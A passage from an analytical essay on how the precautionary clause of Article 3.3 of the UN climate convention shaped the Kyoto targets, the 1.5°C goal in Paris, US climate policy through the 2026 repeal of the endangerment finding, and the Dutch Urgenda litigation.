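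Estrada avoided a debate about the goal in the same way. The European Union had proposed keeping warming below 2°C and carbon dioxide below 550 ppm. The island states had proposed the same temperature limit and a maximum sea-level rise of 20 centimetres. He left both proposals out of his draft, so the negotiators had no agreed level of danger from which to calculate how much to cut emissions.

### How the Kyoto targets were set

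For two years governments argued about whether every developed country should have the same target or whether a formula should give each its own. They proposed formulas based on income, population growth, emissions per person, energy sources and exports, but never agreed on one. Most of the formulas favoured the country that proposed them.

On 8 December 1997, three days before the Kyoto conference ended, Estrada gave the developed countries until three o'clock the next afternoon to submit their emissions targets. None did, so he published his own list. According to Depledge, Estrada started from the targets that countries had already offered and what he had heard about their latest positions, and aimed for the strongest result he could get. The European Union's 8% target was roughly halfway between its own proposal and the American one.

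During the last session he invited governments to submit their final figures. Delegates walked up to the podium, and the secretariat typed their numbers into a blank annex. Iceland complained that its target was unattainable and Luxembourg asked for a footnote, but the meeting otherwise adopted the numbers without debate. The table shows some of the resulting targets, compared with emissions in 1990.

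| Party | Its own proposal | Estrada's list | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% cut by 2010 | −8% | −8% |
| United States | Return to the 1990 level | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | 5% cut, varying by country | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | 3% cut by 2010 | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | No increase | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | None submitted | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | No figure | +10% | +10% |

The proposals did not all cover the same gases, so the first column is only a rough guide. Together, the final targets amounted to a 5.2% cut, averaged over 2008–2012. The island states had asked for a cut in carbon dioxide about four times as large, with a deadline several years earlier.

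These numbers show little sign of scientific precaution. All the countries had the same IPCC report, but their targets ranged from a cut of 8% to an increase of 10%. The ministers in Geneva had noted that even holding concentrations at twice the pre-industrial level would eventually require global emissions to fall by more than half, but nobody derived the 5.2% from that. The dates came from bargaining too. Estrada proposed 2006–2010 as a compromise, then delayed the period by two years after the United States and Canada called it unacceptable. *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol (2003)* also analyses the negotiations partly in terms of interest groups.

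The half of Article 3.3 about cost fits the protocol better. The negotiators included six gases and some forests, allowed developed countries to trade emission rights, and let them earn credits from projects in poorer countries. These arrangements closely match the comprehensive, cooperative and cheap policies described in the article. But the American negotiators wanted them for their own reasons and made them a condition of accepting binding targets, so Article 3.3 probably persuaded no one. The United States never ratified the protocol.

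### The island states' lower limit

In the following years the European Union's limit of 2°C became the usual goal in the negotiations. From 2008 the island states argued that it was too high and demanded 1.5°C. In countries only a few metres above the sea, an extra half degree of warming could make it impossible for people to stay.

At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, heads of government supported a 2°C limit but promised to review it in view of the islands' concerns, as Climate Analytics explains in its *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015). By then more than two-thirds of the Parties preferred 1.5°C, though the largest emitters were not among them.

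In October 2010 negotiators met in Tianjin, China, to prepare the next conference. Their draft, the UNFCCC's *A Shared Vision for long-term cooperative action* (2010), listed limits of 1, 1.5 and 2°C in one paragraph full of square brackets. One of the bracketed phrases was a version of Article 3.3, under which "lack of full scientific certainty about different technologies" should not be a reason for postponing the necessary action.

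The words "about different technologies" in the Tianjin phrase shift the subject from doubts about the threat, which Article 3.3 addresses, to doubts about the remedy, such as whether engineers could ever capture carbon dioxide from power stations cheaply. The addition made sense for a supporter of 1.5°C, because many governments accepted that less warming would be safer but doubted that anyone could achieve it. But it also made the rule harder to defend, because a government has good reason not to stake its whole energy policy on a technology that may not work.

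The Parties did not keep the phrase. At Cancún in December 2010 they adopted a limit of 2°C, called for urgent action "consistent with science and on the basis of equity", and agreed to consider 1.5°C in a review between 2013 and 2015, on the basis of the best available scientific knowledge. They postponed the decision on the stricter limit until they knew more. Article 3.3 advises against that, although a review with a fixed date is a much milder delay than waiting for proof, and 2°C already required far more than governments were doing.

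### The expert review of 2013–2015

The review included a series of meetings between delegates and more than 70 experts, 30 of them from the IPCC. Delegates asked about 260 questions. The two officials who ran the meetings summarised them in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

They acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" than that on 2°C. Few researchers had studied the effects of stopping at 1.5°C, since few had thought it possible. The IPCC's experts therefore used their existing risk assessments instead. They counted each step up in risk level, such as from "low" to "medium", as one unit. The difference between 1.5 and 2°C averaged half a unit per key risk.

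The average difference was half a step, but the experts expected larger differences in particular places. At 1.5°C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, some Arctic sea ice might remain, and most species might be able to move fast enough to keep up with the climate. Crop losses in parts of Africa would be noticeably smaller. For glaciers, permafrost and many human systems, the experts found it hard to tell the effects of the two limits apart.

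The stricter limit also had dangers. Emissions would have to fall sooner, at a higher cost, and some of the policies could slow the reduction of poverty. Temperatures would probably overshoot 1.5°C, so people would have to remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. If they did this by growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon, the crops would compete with food and forests for land.

Experts told the delegates that because the risks were so difficult to predict, there was value in "taking a precautionary approach and adopting a more stringent target". The officials similarly wrote in their summary that because nobody knew whether the damage would grow steadily between 1.5 and 2°C or jump at some point, Parties "may wish to take a precautionary route" and aim as far below 2°C as possible. They recommended treating 2°C as a line to defend, with a buffer zone beneath it, rather than as a limit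 below which everyone would be safe.

This goes further than Article 3.3, under which uncertainty should not be a reason for delay, because the review treated uncertainty as a reason to choose a lower temperature limit. The reasoning resembles the margin of safety in Richard Stewart's classification. Neither the experts' advice nor the officials' recommendation cited Article 3.3. The reasoning may not come from the article at all, since water companies and bridge builders leave safety margins without any treaty.

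The officials did not apply the same caution to carbon removal, whose risks they mentioned but left for the Parties to weigh. A government that feared the failure of carbon removal more than an extra half degree of warming could also have called its position precautionary. Its case would have been weaker, because cutting emissions early keeps the lower limit achievable and leaves less carbon to remove later.

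### From Bonn to Paris

Governments disagreed about how to use the review when they discussed it in Bonn in June 2015. According to Chiew's *2013-2015 review*, some warned against picking and choosing among the findings. Saudi Arabia and others had said much the same about the IPCC's report in 1996. *1.5*, an article in ECO, the newsletter that environmental groups publish at the negotiations, later accused Saudi Arabia of trying, with support from Oman and China, to block clear conclusions from the review. ECO was campaigning for 1.5°C, so this is one side's account.

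The same newsletter quoted Article 3.3 against the Saudi position on 11 December 2015, the day before the Paris conference ended. In *An Ounce of Prevention Is Worth a Pound of Cure (2015)*, ECO noted that some countries had questioned the scientific basis for 1.5°C and reminded them of the article, adding "remember it?" It quoted the rule about scientific certainty but left out the clause on cost that comes next. In 1996, Wigley and his co-authors had quoted the clause on cost and left out the rule about certainty.

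The campaigners at least partly prevailed. In Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, the Parties aim to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, which they recognise would significantly reduce the risks. But the French hosts had already put this wording into the draft they circulated on the evening of 10 December, so the quotation in the newsletter cannot have led to it. The agreement's preamble refers to the convention's principles, including equity and common but differentiated responsibilities, without mentioning precaution.

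### The case for influence

The evidence for a 1.5°C limit was thin, which weakened its supporters' case. An opponent could accept climate change and still say that 2°C was the established goal and that scientists should study the lower one first. The island states and their allies could answer with the precautionary principle, which every Party had accepted in 1992. Since the Parties normally decide by consensus, an argument that makes an objection look unreasonable can be useful even if it does not persuade the objector.

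The expert review also seems to have influenced the text. It recommended keeping warming "well below 2°C", the phrase that the Parties adopted seven months later. Negotiators had used similar words before, so the shared phrase does not prove influence. But the recommendation came from officials appointed to inform this decision, who gave the uncertainty about 1.5°C as a reason for it.

The order of events also supports this view. In Paris the Parties asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which it published in October 2018, almost three years after they had set the goal. The report found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The outlook for reefs was worse than the experts had suggested in the review, but the report confirmed that the half degree mattered. If the Parties had waited for it before setting the goal, they would have had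 better evidence but almost three fewer years to act on it.

### The case against

A government can also set a goal for purely political reasons before the evidence is complete. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the limit to diplomatic negotiations and describes climate science and politics as dependent on each other. On this account, which does not depend on a precaution clause, diplomats chose the number, scientists then studied it because diplomats had chosen it, and the studies gave it more authority.

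The bargaining in Paris explains most of the result. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had assembled a "high ambition coalition" of island states, poor countries and the European Union, and the United States joined it during the conference. Once the Americans and Europeans supported a mention of 1.5°C, Saudi Arabia could keep it out only by risking the blame for wrecking the whole agreement. The rich countries, in turn, got a statement in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage gives no basis for the liability or compensation the islands had long wanted.

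The limit was also fairly easy to accept, because the Parties have to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C together while each decides its own emission target. Adopting the limit on 12 December did not require any country to cut its emissions more than it had already planned.

Only the last of the three questions about influence is difficult to answer for Paris. Campaigners cited Article 3.3 and got much of what they wanted, but no government is known to have changed its position because of it. Without the article, the island states would still have demanded 1.5°C, and the coalition would still have had its reasons to agree. Precautionary reasoning probably did help to get "well below" into the text, through the expert review. That phrase is part of a goal, and goals can matter later. Judges, for example, have used the temperature limits to assess governments' targets.

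Article 3.3 is about measures, however, and the Parties recorded that theirs fell short. In the same decision, they noted that their plans would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030. To keep warming below 2°C, they would have to reduce that to 40 billion. They did not yet have a figure for 1.5°C and left the IPCC to find one.

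## The United States: uncertainty as a reason to refuse, 1992–2026

The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the climate convention, in October 1992, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. But American officials continued to cite scientific uncertainty as a reason for not limiting emissions, usually alongside reasons that Article 3.3 allows. The country is therefore a useful test of whether accepting the article changed what a reluctant government did.

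### No-regrets measures and the case for ratification

The administration of the first President Bush began by accepting something close to the later rule. In early 1989 his secretary of state, James Baker, told an IPCC working group that governments probably could not wait until scientists had settled every question. He wanted them to start with steps that made sense for other reasons, such as saving energy and replanting forests. Baker then withdrew from the subject because of a possible conflict of interest, but these "no-regrets" measures became American policy. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the policy as a response to the uncertain science.

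A government with a no-regrets policy never has to decide how serious the threat is. The EPA's Green Lights programme, for example, encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. A company that spends $100,000 on new lamps and saves $40,000 a year on electricity gets its money back in two and a half years, whether or not the planet warms. If the same company pays an extra $2 million for a cleaner boiler and saves nothing on fuel, the money is wasted unless warming is a real danger, so the company needs a further reason to buy it, such as precaution.

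Three White House officials had the most influence on the policy. Hecht and Tirpak report that the officials did not think the evidence of warming justified the cost of reducing it. They also worried about having to pay developing countries and had no reliable estimate of what emissions cuts would cost at home. The president's economists estimated the cost at $800 billion to $3.6 trillion by 2100, while a congressional office thought the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost.

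In April 1992 the government calculated that existing programmes would bring emissions in 2000 to within 1.5–6% of the 1990 level. The White House still refused a binding target, because population growth, economic growth or a change in fuel prices could push emissions up and force the government to take expensive measures. Article 3.3 does not exclude this argument, because its rule covers only a lack of "scientific" certainty and this uncertainty was about the economy.

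The United States ratified the convention easily because it required so little. The Bush administration thought existing laws were enough to carry it out, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee stated that any later agreement on targets and timetables would need the Senate's consent. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* recounts that the Senate approved the convention by voice vote with no opposition. Bush called the treaty a "first step" in a long international effort.

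Malone and Malone (1992) argued in *Guidelines for the United Nations' Environmental Conference*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, that the evidence "needs to be more solid" before governments imposed costly regulations. Article 3.3 rules out almost exactly this argument. The senators accepted the article without having to choose between it and the think tank's view, because no costly regulation was being proposed.

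### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

President Clinton accepted the science and promised in 1993 to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Congress rejected the broad energy tax he proposed that year, and his climate plan relied mostly on voluntary programmes. American emissions in 2000 were about 14% above the 1990 level. Clinton did not use uncertainty as an excuse and still failed to cut emissions, which suggests that doubts about the science were not the main obstacle.

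On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate set out its own objections in a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Senators voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. The resolution was not binding, but Clinton could not ignore it, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

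The senators called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed", an objection that only makes sense if emissions do harm. They did not mention scientific uncertainty, so Byrd, who took the evidence of warming seriously, could vote with Hagel, who doubted it.

The resolution conflicted more directly with Article 3.1, which says rich countries should take the lead, than with Article 3.3. It also went against the Berlin Mandate's promise to developing countries, which the United States had accepted in 1995. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

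### President George W. Bush's letter

During his 2000 campaign, George W. Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. Four Republican senators, including Hagel, wrote to him in March 2001 to ask about this promise and Kyoto. He rejected both in his reply of 13 March, for different reasons.

Bush wrote that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would cause serious harm to the American economy. He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote. He brought up the science only when explaining why he had dropped the limits on power plants. A new government study had found that the limits would raise electricity prices, California was short of power, and nobody sold equipment for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. He also thought carbon dioxide was not a "pollutant" under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution.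 He added that caution was especially important given the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions.

Bush's objections to Kyoto in the letter were therefore its cost and its exemption of developing countries. He used the phrase about science only against the power plant limits, where it was one of several arguments.

In a speech on 11 June, he put more weight on scientific uncertainty, saying that nobody knew how much of the warming was natural or how far and how fast the climate would change. He also called the Kyoto targets arbitrary. This fairly described how Raúl Estrada-Oyuela and the delegates had set them, but it criticized the bargaining rather than climate science.

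The letter probably did not breach Article 3.3, because the article uses the word "should" and includes a clause on cost. A Party can also refuse one protocol and still follow the article. But under the article, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be "a reason" for postponing measures, even one reason among several. In the passage on power plants, Bush used uncertainty as an additional reason for dropping a measure against climate change, which went against the article's recommendation.

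Harris (2008), in *Derogating the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the administration did have a precautionary policy, but a weak one that gave most weight to cost and relied more on adapting to climate change than on preventing it. He concedes that this might be justified if the climate changed slowly and steadily, because people would have time to adjust. The policy therefore depended on a fairly confident forecast of slow, steady change, even though the administration's officials said the science was too uncertain to make one.

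Uncertainty was also politically useful. In a memo that became public in 2003, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised his party to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" in the climate debate. In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that Philip Cooney, a White House official who had worked for the oil industry's main lobby group, had edited government climate reports to emphasise doubt. Neither man seems to have considered that the United States had promised in the convention not to argue this way.

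### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 a group of private organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the head of the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in his judgment, contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA refused in 2003. It thought it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and that doing so would be unwise even if it could. One reason it gave was that scientists could not "unequivocally" establish the link between the gases and the observed warming. It also preferred voluntary programmes and did not want to weaken the president's position in talks with developing countries.

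Massachusetts and other states sued, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, and it limited the reasons the agency could give for not making a decision:

- If the agency judges that the gases endanger health or welfare, it must regulate them.
- If it judges that they do not, it need not regulate.
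- If the science is so uncertain that the agency cannot form a reasoned judgment, it may decline to decide, but it must say so and be ready to defend this in court.
- If the agency can form a judgment despite some remaining doubt, it has to do so.

The agency's preferences about foreign policy and voluntary programmes did not count, because they had nothing to do with whether the gases were dangerous. If, for example, its scientists thought there was a 70% chance that emissions were causing serious harm, the agency could not put off the decision until the figure reached 95%. It could wait if they had no basis for any estimate. Antonin Scalia, writing for the dissenting justices, said that the act let the agency defer its judgment for reasons like the ones it had given, including the state of the science.

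Like Article 3.3, the majority's rule does not treat some remaining uncertainty as a good enough reason to delay a response. But the court did not take the rule from the convention. It mentioned the treaty only as background, calling it a "nonbinding agreement", and did not cite Article 3.3.

The American rule is also older than the treaty. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol and said that the law required regulators to prevent harm "even if the regulator is less than certain that harm is otherwise inevitable". In 1977, 13 years before ministers in Bergen agreed on their sentence about scientific certainty, Congress added the words "may reasonably be anticipated" to the law, partly to confirm that approach.

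The ruling had an effect that Article 3.3 never had in the United States, because the states could take the EPA to court and the agency had to respond, though it did so slowly. In December 2007 the EPA emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, but officials there refused to open the email. The agency did not issue a finding until Barack Obama was president.

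### The endangerment finding and its repeal

In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the danger. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the agency drew on assessments by the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. Vehicles of these types produced 4.3% of global emissions. The agency admitted that it would normally require a larger share for local pollution, but argued that with so many sources, each had to do its part. In 2012 an appeals court upheld the finding and rejected the industry's argument that the science was too uncertain. The finding became the basis for limits on emissions from cars and trucks, and the agency made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

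In August 2025, under President Trump, the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, partly on scientific grounds. The arguments came from a report that five scientists had written for the Department of Energy. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* lists three of them:

- The 2009 finding rested on assumptions that were too pessimistic.
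- It left out the benefits of a warmer climate.
- Predictions of warming and its effects were very uncertain.

The National Academy of Sciences disagreed and told the agency that the evidence had become stronger since 2009. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal court ruled in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

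The EPA left these arguments out of its final decision, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February. The agency wrote that its head "continues to harbor concerns" about the science but that it was making no new finding on it. Trump called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement, according to Chemnick's *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (2026).

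The EPA relied on three other grounds. It read "air pollution" in the act as meaning pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. It also argued that the standards were futile, because in its modelling, eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles, old and new, would reduce warming in 2100 by 0.037°C and sea level by 1.4 centimetres.

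The futility argument has some force for a government acting alone, because American drivers would pay for the standards while most of the benefit went to other countries. But 0.037°C is about 3% of the 1.28°C of further warming that the EPA projected between 2027 and 2100. If the world's emissions came from 35 sources of that size, cutting any one of them could be called futile, even though together they would cause all of the warming. The EPA made this point itself in 2009.

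The EPA probably changed its grounds for strategic reasons. The Harvard lawyers think the agency expected to lose in court if it relied on the scientific claims. A victory on legal grounds would also last longer. A later government could replace a finding that the science is too uncertain, but if the courts agree that the act gives the EPA no power over climate change, only Congress can restore that power.

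The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, and two dozen states, along with health and environmental groups, are challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In June, carmakers asked the court not to bring the standards back (Guillén 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). According to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments in mid-August. The case may reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still sits. Three of the four dissenters do (Georgetown Law, *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*).

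### Leaving the convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the convention and the IPCC. In the order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026), his only reason is that belonging to them is "contrary to the interests of the United States", and he does not mention scientific uncertainty.

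Under Article 25 of the convention, a Party can leave by giving a year's notice. The United Nations recorded the American notice on 27 February 2026, so the United States remains a Party and Article 3.3 applies to it until 27 February 2027. It had largely stopped taking part before it gave notice. Just Security points out that in 2025 the United States stayed away from key meetings and did not submit its mandatory report on emissions. It had also given notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, which it did on 27 January 2026.

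The treaty allows the withdrawal. Most American lawyers think a president may leave a treaty without asking the Senate, but this is less certain because the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979. A later president could rejoin 90 days after depositing the necessary document. The Just Security article argues that the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough for this, although no court has tested the question.

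Leaving the IPCC is hard to justify by pointing to scientific uncertainty. A government that delays action because it expects to learn more has a reason to support research, and the George W. Bush administration spent close to $2 billion a year on climate science. The claim to be waiting for better evidence is much weaker when a government also leaves the main body that assesses this research.

### Cost and fairness as the real grounds

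A defender of American policy can argue that Article 3.3 was irrelevant because the country refused on grounds of cost and equity, which the treaty itself recognises in Articles 3.3 and 3.1 respectively. Much of the record supports this defence. The senators of 1997 did not mention uncertainty, Clinton accepted the science and still could not pass an energy tax, and Bush's letter rejected Kyoto over its cost and its exemptions.

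The fear of high costs also had some basis. In 1998 the government's estimates of Kyoto's cost ranged from about 0.1% of national income with extensive trade in emission rights to about 4% without such trade. The worry about developing countries proved justified in one respect, as China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 and now emits more than twice as much.

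The fairness argument is weaker by the convention's own standard, which is that rich countries should go first. In 2001 the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 3 tonnes in China and 1 in India. The United States had accepted in 1992, and again in Berlin, that rich countries should go first, though a senator could reasonably think this a bad bargain.

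The cost argument is also difficult to separate from the science. As in the two-period example, a government that thinks severe warming is unlikely will consider almost any cost of preventing it too high. George H. W. Bush's advisers reasoned this way when they concluded that the evidence did not justify the cost. They could have truthfully called their objection economic, even though it depended largely on doubts about the science.

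George W. Bush seems to have thought the threat of climate change too uncertain or too distant to be worth spending much money on, whatever the terms. If cost had been his only objection to Kyoto, he would have had a reason to look for a cheaper way to make substantial cuts. Instead, in 2002 he set a goal of reducing emissions per dollar of national income by 18% over ten years, when his own officials expected a fall of 14% without any new policy. His administration also opposed a bill by the senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman, which would have capped emissions at their 2000 level from 2010 and let companies trade permits to keep the cost down. The Senate rejected the bill in 2003 by 55 votes to 43.

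No Party tried to hold the United States to Article 3.3 through the convention's dispute procedures, and the article contained nothing that American courts could enforce. Officials could therefore cite uncertainty when it suited them and drop it when another reason worked better. The similar rule in the Clean Air Act was enforceable, and it contributed to a finding and a series of vehicle standards, but only under a president who wanted them. Under a later president who did not, the EPA repealed the standards, though the rule was probably one reason the agency removed its scientific arguments from the final decision.

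## Courts: the Urgenda case and the World Court's opinion of 2025

American courts could not enforce Article 3.3, but Dutch courts at three levels considered it between 2015 and 2019 in the Urgenda case, which ended with a binding order to cut emissions. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), or World Court, considered the article in an advisory opinion in July 2025. In both proceedings, the judges used precaution mainly to interpret other, firmer legal duties.

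### The claim against the Dutch state

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, sued the state in 2013, partly on behalf of 886 citizens. It asked the district court in The Hague to order the state to cut Dutch greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020, or at least to 25% below it. These figures came from a scenario in the IPCC's 2007 report, in which developed countries as a group had to cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020 for a better than even chance of staying below 2°C.

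Until 2011, the Dutch government aimed to cut emissions by 30%. In 2009, its environment minister told parliament that developed countries had not yet offered the 25–40% cuts needed to stay on "a credible track" towards the 2°C goal. The government later replaced its 30% target with its share of a 20% cut for the European Union as a whole. By 2015, forecasters expected Dutch emissions in 2020 to be only 14–17% below the 1990 level.

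On 24 June 2015 the district court ordered a cut of at least 25%. The court of appeal upheld the order on 9 October 2018, as did the Supreme Court on 20 December 2019. The district court chose the bottom of the range because it thought anything higher was for the government to decide. The government could also choose how to make the cut.

The Dutch state accepted that climate change was dangerous and that emissions had to fall by 80–95% by 2050, but it disputed the pace. Its lawyers argued that several paths led to the same goal, so the country could cut less before 2020 and more afterwards, perhaps with technology to capture carbon dioxide. They also cited uncertainty about how serious the problem was and how well the solutions would work. In 1996, Wigley and his colleagues had made a similar case for cutting later.

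The state's other main defence was that the Netherlands produced only about 0.5% of the world's emissions. The state calculated that the extra cut would be between 0.04% and 0.09% of the global total. Article 3.3 is little help against this defence, which has nothing to do with scientific uncertainty.

### The district court's duty of care

The district court held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the climate convention, because states owe the duties in it to one another and not to their citizens. It decided the case under the Dutch law of negligence. The leading precedent, from 1965, concerns a delivery man who left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer who fell in. In negligence cases, judges consider how likely an accident was, how bad it could have been and how much trouble it would have been to take precautions.

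The convention still affected the case indirectly. Dutch judges interpret open terms such as "due care" in line with the country's international obligations, a practice the court called a "reflex effect". The court therefore used Article 3's principles, including precaution, to help decide how careful the state had to be. It concluded that the state could not postpone measures solely because scientists were unsure of their precise effect.

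The court thought the convention allowed governments to consider a "cost-benefit ratio", which gives them more leeway than the text of Article 3.3, which mentions only cost-effectiveness. This did not help the state, which had apparently considered a 30% cut cost-effective until about 2010. At the hearing, its lawyers confirmed that the country could still meet the European Union's conditional 30% target if other developed countries made comparable cuts. They gave no figures to show that 25% would be too expensive. A government with good evidence of very high costs might have won on this reading.

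### The appeal: uncertainty about the remedy

The court of appeal based the order on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life. Dutch residents can rely on both articles in Dutch courts, and an interest group can sue on their behalf. A government that knows of a real and imminent threat to these rights must take reasonable steps against it. The court readily found such a threat because the state had accepted most of the climate science.

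The judges then answered the state's argument about uncertainty. They pointed out that the uncertainties could also mean that things would turn out worse than expected, for example if the climate passed a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. Citing the precautionary principle and its place in the climate convention, they held that the state could not use uncertainty about whether the ordered cut would work as a reason to refuse to do more. It was enough that the cut was highly likely to help. According to *Urgenda Climate Change Judgment Survives Appeal in the Netherlands*, a comment from the international conservation union IUCN, governments have raised similar objections in many other climate cases.

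Precaution also affected how the court treated forecasts. By 2018, forecasters expected emissions to be 23% lower in 2020 than in 1990, with a range of 19–27%. Much of the apparent progress since 2015 came from a new calculation method that raised the estimate of 1990 emissions. The state could argue that it was close to 25% and might get there anyway. The judges called the margin of uncertainty unacceptable and, partly because of the precautionary principle, required measures that were as safe as possible. By the same reasoning, a dike that must hold back 4 metres of water is inadequate if engineers expect it to hold between 3 and 4.3 metres. Like the expert review of 2013–2015, the judges went further than Article 3.3 and treated uncertainty as a reason for a margin of safety.

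A law blog's comment, *Groundbreaking Climate Case* (2018), welcomed the passage on scientific certainty but said it fitted badly with the earlier requirement of a "real" threat. Lawyers usually distinguish prevention, which deals with known risks, from precaution, which deals with uncertain ones. If the state had no duty until the threat was real, precaution did not lower the threshold for that duty. The two passages can be reconciled, however, because the earlier one requires the danger to be real, while the passage on scientific certainty concerns doubt about the remedy.

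### The Supreme Court and carbon removal

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) also relied on human rights. It quoted the first sentence of Article 3.3, under which Parties should take precautionary measures, alongside Articles 3.1 and 4. From these it concluded that every state is obliged to take the necessary measures, according to its responsibilities and means. This helped it reject the argument that the Netherlands' share of emissions was small, since otherwise any country could excuse itself by pointing to the others. The word "should" in Article 3 is a weak basis for an obligation, but Article 4 and the general rule that states must not harm one another, which the court also cited, make the conclusion more convincing.

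The Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied Article 3.3 most clearly to carbon removal. The state argued that the IPCC's report of 2013–2014 had superseded the range of 25–40%, because it contained other ways to stay below 2°C. But 87% of those scenarios relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and no technology could yet do this on a sufficient scale. The court held that basing policy on such scenarios would mean taking irresponsible risks, contrary to the precaution that human rights law and Article 3.3 both require. The officials who ran the expert review of 2013–2015 had left governments to weigh the risks of carbon removal, but the court counted those risks against a government that wanted to cut emissions later.

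The court gave precaution two smaller roles. It noted that the limits of 1.5 and 2°C were estimates and that dangerous changes could begin below them, which was a reason to do more. It also criticised the state for failing to explain why, given the need for precaution, a cut of 20% by 2020 was still responsible. When asked how the country would catch up later, the state had said only that there "are certainly possibilities".

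The state therefore lost partly because it did not produce evidence. Article 3.3 does not assign the burden of proof, so the judges based this part of their reasoning on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Under that case law, a government that leaves some people with a heavy burden for the benefit of everyone else must justify doing so with detailed and rigorous data.

### How much depended on Article 3.3

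The table separates the main steps towards the order.

| Step | Main support | Contribution of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The state owes residents protection | Negligence law in 2015, human rights in 2018 and 2019 | Helped to define the care required |
| The cut must be at least 25% | The IPCC's range, its repetition at climate conferences and the state's own former target | A reason not to rely on carbon removal instead |
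| Uncertainty about the remedy is no defence | The precautionary principle, including Article 3.3 | The main argument in 2018 |
| A small share of emissions is no defence | Human rights, Articles 3 and 4, and the rule against harming other states | Minor |
| The state must justify doing less | European human rights case law | Supporting |

The court of appeal and the Supreme Court would probably have reached the same result without Article 3.3. European human rights law already covered dangers that might not materialise, and the European Court of Human Rights had referred to precaution in 2009, in a case about a Romanian gold mine that used cyanide. Even on carbon removal, Urgenda had submitted a report by European science academies that found only "limited realistic potential", and the state had not adequately answered it. The district court relied more on the convention, because it used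 the principles in Article 3 to decide what due care meant, but precaution was only one of those principles.

The size of the cut was the part of the order most open to criticism. The IPCC had given a range for developed countries as a group and had not assigned a share to each. The judges reasoned that a rich country with high emissions per person had no obvious claim to do less than the average. That is plausible for the Netherlands, but a poorer developed country could have made a better case for a smaller cut.

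### What the Dutch government did

The government appealed twice but had to comply in the meantime. It closed the Hemweg coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years early. In April 2020 it announced a package of about €3 billion, which included less use of coal, subsidies for saving energy and many measures from a list that Urgenda had drawn up. A cap on the output of the remaining coal plants began in January 2022, too late for the deadline, and the government lifted it that June after Russia reduced its gas supplies to Europe.

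Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, first estimated that emissions in 2020 were 24.5% below the 1990 level and later revised the figure to just over 25%. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, an entry in a database of court rulings, lists the judgment as implemented.

The government would probably have missed the target without the unusual conditions of 2020. Late in 2019 its environmental assessment agency still expected a cut of about 23%. Emissions then fell by about 8% in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, a mild winter and cheap gas that displaced coal. In 2021 they rose again, to about 24% below the 1990 level. Still, the order did change policy, most clearly on coal.

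### Article 3.3 before the World Court

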